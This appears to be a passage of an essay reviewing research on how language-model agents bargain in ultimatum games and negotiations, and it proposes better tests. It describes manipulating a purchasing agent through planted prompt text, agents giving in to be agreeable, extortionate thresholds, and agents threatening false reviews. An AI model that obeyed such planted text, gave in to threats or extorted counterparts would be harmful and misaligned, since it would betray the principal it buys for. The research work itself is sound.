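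The researchers focused on Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In their gambling tasks, even a mild description of fear in the prompt stopped the model from gambling at all, while changing its internal activity had more gradual effects. They warn that someone could use such prompts to manipulate a model's decisions. A seller who slipped a sad story into a purchasing agent's instructions might lose the sale, but a rival could do the same to make the agent reject the seller's offer.

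Describing a personality in the prompt affects the offers models make more than their responses to offers. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025), 17 open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, divided €40. The proposer could only split the money equally or keep €32 and offer €8. As the prompts described an increasingly selfish character, from someone who puts fairness first to someone who ruthlessly exploits others, the share of equal offers fell from 91% to 17%.

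When the same models received the €8 offer, they accepted it between 75% and 92% of the time, and the personality made little difference. That isn't surprising, since a selfish responder could take the €8 for the money or refuse it because she wants more. Ferraz and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether selfish people accept or refuse such offers, so their human comparison is hard to use here.

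Researchers can also prompt models to be greedy. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 games in which two players had to split $10, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, two Llama 3 models and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. If the players hadn't agreed after five rounds of offers, both got nothing. The researchers expected a greedy proposer to open by claiming at least 70% and a greedy responder to end with at least 60%.

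Two such players can't both succeed, yet they reached a deal in 93.7% of their games, so at least one must nearly always have settled for less than the researchers expected. In a correction of October 2026, Yadav and colleagues report that the models almost always chose strategies that matched their assigned character, but greedy and selfless players still ended up with less extreme shares than expected. They suggest that training on human preferences restrains the models. If so, a developer could weaken that restraint by training an agent for profit alone. Refusing an offer gave up the whole sum only in the fifth round, so the earlier refusals were haggling.

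Fan and colleagues changed how Llama 3.3 70B responded to offers without changing its prompt. They recorded the model's internal activity while it accepted and rejected offers, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart, which gave them a direction in that activity. By adding a larger or smaller multiple of that direction while the model worked, they could aim for a lowest acceptable offer anywhere from 30 to 60 tokens out of 100. At 60, the model would reject an even split. Their control weakened towards the extremes of this range.

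The researchers labelled acceptance as high altruism and refusal as low altruism. But a responder who cares only about money also accepts every low offer, so acceptance alone doesn't show whether a responder is kind or just indifferent to fairness. The experiment does show that the change from refusing $2 to refusing $5 can be a matter of degree inside a model. A developer who strengthened a model's tendency to refuse $2 in order to protect customers would have to check that the model hadn't also started refusing $5.

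Ordinary prompting also moved the threshold. When Fan and colleagues described the model as altruistic, it accepted 10 tokens. The threshold ranged from about 10 to 40 when they showed the model six worked examples and varied how many ended in acceptance.

### Playing a famous game

The ultimatum game appears in thousands of articles and textbooks, from which a model may have learned what people do, what game theorists recommend, and even that sadness increases refusals. Tak and colleagues suggest this as one reason emotion had such a consistent effect in their ultimatum game.

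Other evidence supports this. Fan and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns with readable descriptions. When Llama 3.3 processed an offer, the most active patterns included one about game theory and one about research studies and the tasks their participants perform. Polachek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 drew on what it had learned about such games when working out its offers.

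Repeating published results can't be the whole explanation. Textbooks also report that people give less in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, but five of the ten models gave more. Araujo and Uhlig called this kind of repetition "parrot mode" and judged from the models' explanations that it played little or no part. That evidence is weak, since they also say the explanations are unreliable. Liu and colleagues argue that training data can't account for their result because asking about emotions changed the models' choices. But training data could also explain that change, since they contain many stories in which people describe their anger and then act on it.

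A model that has learned about the game may behave differently in a negotiation that doesn't resemble it. It might refuse $1 out of $10 because responders are known to refuse such offers, but then let its principal pay $980 for a printer when a price of $900 would split the gain equally.

### Negotiations that nearly always end in a deal

Agents that bargain in longer exchanges rarely fail to agree. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had agents bargain over tasks with a calculable best outcome, running 30 trials in each condition with two models. When the agents could talk freely, they reached agreement in about 97% of trials with one model and 93% with the other. When they had to follow a fixed sequence of offers and replies, they always agreed.

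A high rate of agreement could mean that the agents found fair terms or that one side gave in. In their own trials, Albayaydh and Zhao saw agents concede too early, and they suggest that training models to be agreeable may be one cause. GPT-5 mini's threshold suggests a different reason for accepting $1. Agreeableness would be more worrying for a principal, because an agent that accepts $1 to be agreeable might also give in to threats.

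In the fixed format, agents could only offer, counteroffer, accept, reject or disclose. They couldn't threaten harm, which rules out Alice's button, but they could still demand nine tenths by rejecting everything else. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded real belongings, but a completed sale doesn't show which prices they would have refused.

### Testing both refusals

None of these experiments presents the same model with both the $5 refusal and the $9 refusal and gives it a reason to choose between them. Tak and colleagues tested only offers below half the sum, and Ferraz and colleagues tested only an offer of a fifth. Fan and colleagues tested offers up to the whole sum and raised a model's threshold above half, but did so by altering its internal activity. The Osaka researchers sent GPT-5.4 every offer from 0 to 100, but didn't ask it to bargain hard. Llama 3.2's 69% is the closest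 result to a spontaneous $9 refusal, but that model is far weaker than any a firm would trust with its purchasing.

A better test would let the responder announce a threshold before the proposer makes an offer. In half the games, the proposer would be a program that meets any threshold up to $9. In the other half, it would be a program that meets a $9 threshold only half the time and otherwise offers $5. We would tell the responder which program it faced. Announcing $9 and rejecting anything less earns $9 against the first program and an average of $4.50 against the second, while announcing $5 earns $5 against both. A model that announces $5 to both programs is applying a standard of fairness, while one that announces $9 only to the first is using its threshold to extort money when the proposer will give in.

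The experimenters would then offer $5 to a model that had announced a $9 minimum, to check whether it follows through. If it refuses, it gives up $5 to deprive the other side of $5. If it accepts, it was bluffing. They should also ask for decisions that no proposer will learn about. A model that refuses $1 in public but accepts it in private is refusing in order to influence offers. One that refuses in both cases is behaving more like Yamagishi's participants, and its principal gives up the money and gets nothing in return.

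Each model should face every whole-dollar offer at least a hundred times. That is enough to distinguish a model that always accepts $4 from one that follows Yudkowsky's formula and accepts it about 83% of the time. The test should be run with no instructions, with "get a fair price", and with "get the lowest price you can", because many principals will write the last of these.

The same model should also play both sides, to show whether its threshold still allows a deal with a copy of itself.

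Finally, the experimenters should repeat everything as a printer sale, with no mention of games or experiments. Refusing to pay more than $900 is equivalent to the $5 refusal, and refusing to pay more than $820 is equivalent to the $9 refusal. A third version could give the buyer something harmful to threaten, such as publishing a false review. A model might pass the textbook version because its training data described it, but still threaten to publish the review when its principal asks for the lowest price.
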